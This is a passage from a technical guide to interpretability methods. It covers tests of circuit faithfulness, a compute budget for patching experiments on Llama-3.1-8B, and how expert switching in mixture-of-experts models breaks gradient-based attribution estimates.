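A circuit should reproduce the behaviour much better than random circuits of the same size. The probability of it beating 100 random circuits by chance is about 1%. The random circuits should contain the same types of component from the same layers, because removing almost any heads from an early layer can damage a model. Owusu and colleagues tested random sets of edges, which did much worse than the circuits from EAP-IG.

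The test prompts should be new. The researcher can also resample the original 50 pairs and rank the components again to see how much the selection depends on the sample. This needs no more forward passes if they have stored each pair's effects.

An instruction-tuned version of a model needs its own test. Owusu and colleagues kept 5% of the edges in Qwen2.5-7B and measured faithfulness, or how much of the effect of a low number those edges accounted for. The model's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92, but the circuit from the instruction-tuned version had 0.29, even though the two circuits shared about 65% of their edges.

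Claims about several families must also meet *Criterion E6*, from an online set of validity criteria for interpretability research. It requires a test in a second family, and another size of GPT-2 does not count as one. Researchers must also state how they match components between the models and how good a match they would expect by chance.

### A budget for Llama-3.1-8B

The table adds up the tests for one task with 50 prompt pairs, counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

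| Test | Calculation | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4 × 50 | 200 |
| All heads | 1,024 × 50 | 51,200 |
| All whole MLP layers | 32 × 50 | 1,600 |
| The 300 neurons with the largest estimates | 300 × 50 | 15,000 |
| 300 random neurons from the rest | 300 × 50 | 15,000 |
| Random subsets for the AtP\* test | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The circuit, 100 random circuits, the full model and the empty circuit, on 50 new pairs | 103 × 50 | 5,150 |
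| **Total** | | **93,150** |

This would take about 14 minutes at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B. The 5,000 subsets are only a starting point, and the test should continue until the limit is below the smallest effect that would matter.

If compute is limited, it makes sense to use fewer prompt pairs for the heads first, since the heads account for more than half of the total passes. Using 10 pairs instead of 50 would save about 41,000 passes and still show whether the estimates are badly wrong.

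### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer scores many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only the few with the highest scores. A patch can change these scores enough that a later layer uses a different expert, which changes the output abruptly.

Suppose a router gives expert A a score of 1.0 and expert B a score of 0.9, and uses only the higher-scoring one. A adds 2 to the metric and B would add 5. A patch that lowers A's score by 0.2 switches the model to B and raises the metric by 3. The gradient at the starting point describes only small changes with A still in use, so the attribution patching estimate leaves out this jump. Averaging gradients along a path leaves it out too, because the jump isn't part of the slope before or after the switch.

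Xu and colleagues measured this problem in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which both use eight experts per token in each of these layers. They replaced one active expert with an inactive one in each of up to three layers, then compared the estimated and exact changes in the logit difference between two answers. On questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the average error of plain attribution patching was about half the average effect in both models.

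They then tried Zhang and Wang's five-step correction, with later layers either free to change experts or restricted to their original ones. These results are for replacements in two or three layers at once:

| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements that change the experts in a later layer | 92% | 84% |
| Average size of the exact effect | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average error, experts free to change | 0.055 | 0.122 |
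| Average error, original experts kept | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
| Average difference between the two exact effects | 0.058 | 0.123 |

The estimates are almost perfect when the original experts are kept, but keeping them changes the effect being estimated. The last row shows that the exact effects with and without expert switching differ by about as much as the original error. The correction estimates the effect without switching very well, and nearly all of its error comes from the switches. Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 20 made almost no difference.

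Xu and colleagues also developed a method that predicts which experts later layers will use. It reduced the error by 22–63% compared with the five-step correction, but it takes more compute than exact patching. Since they replaced experts, their results don't show how often patching an attention head causes a switch.

Nguyen found a similar problem when using integrated gradients to score the input tokens of OLMoE. The scores should add up to the total change in the output, and any gap should shrink as the number of steps increases, but the median gap was 56% of the change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Keeping the original experts reduced the 200-step gap to 17%. Smaller trials on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral showed the same general pattern. A gap that doesn't shrink with more steps is a useful warning sign in a new model.

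Two checks are worth adding for mixture-of-experts models. The first, in Step 3, is to record which experts the model uses in each exact run and report the error separately for patches that change the selection. The second, in Step 5, is to flag components whose estimated effect on a later router's scores is larger than the gap between the lowest-scoring selected expert and the highest-scoring unselected one. This second check is inferred from how routers work and still needs testing.

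Patching an expert also requires a suitable control. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models (2026)* uses exact patching to compare an expert with another active expert that has a similar router weight. Mixtral uses only two experts per token, so the only possible control is the other active one, whatever its weight. Patching the selected expert in Mixtral restored less of the right answer than patching the control, even with both patches scaled to the same length. Without the control, the selected expert could have looked like the place where Mixtral stores the fact.
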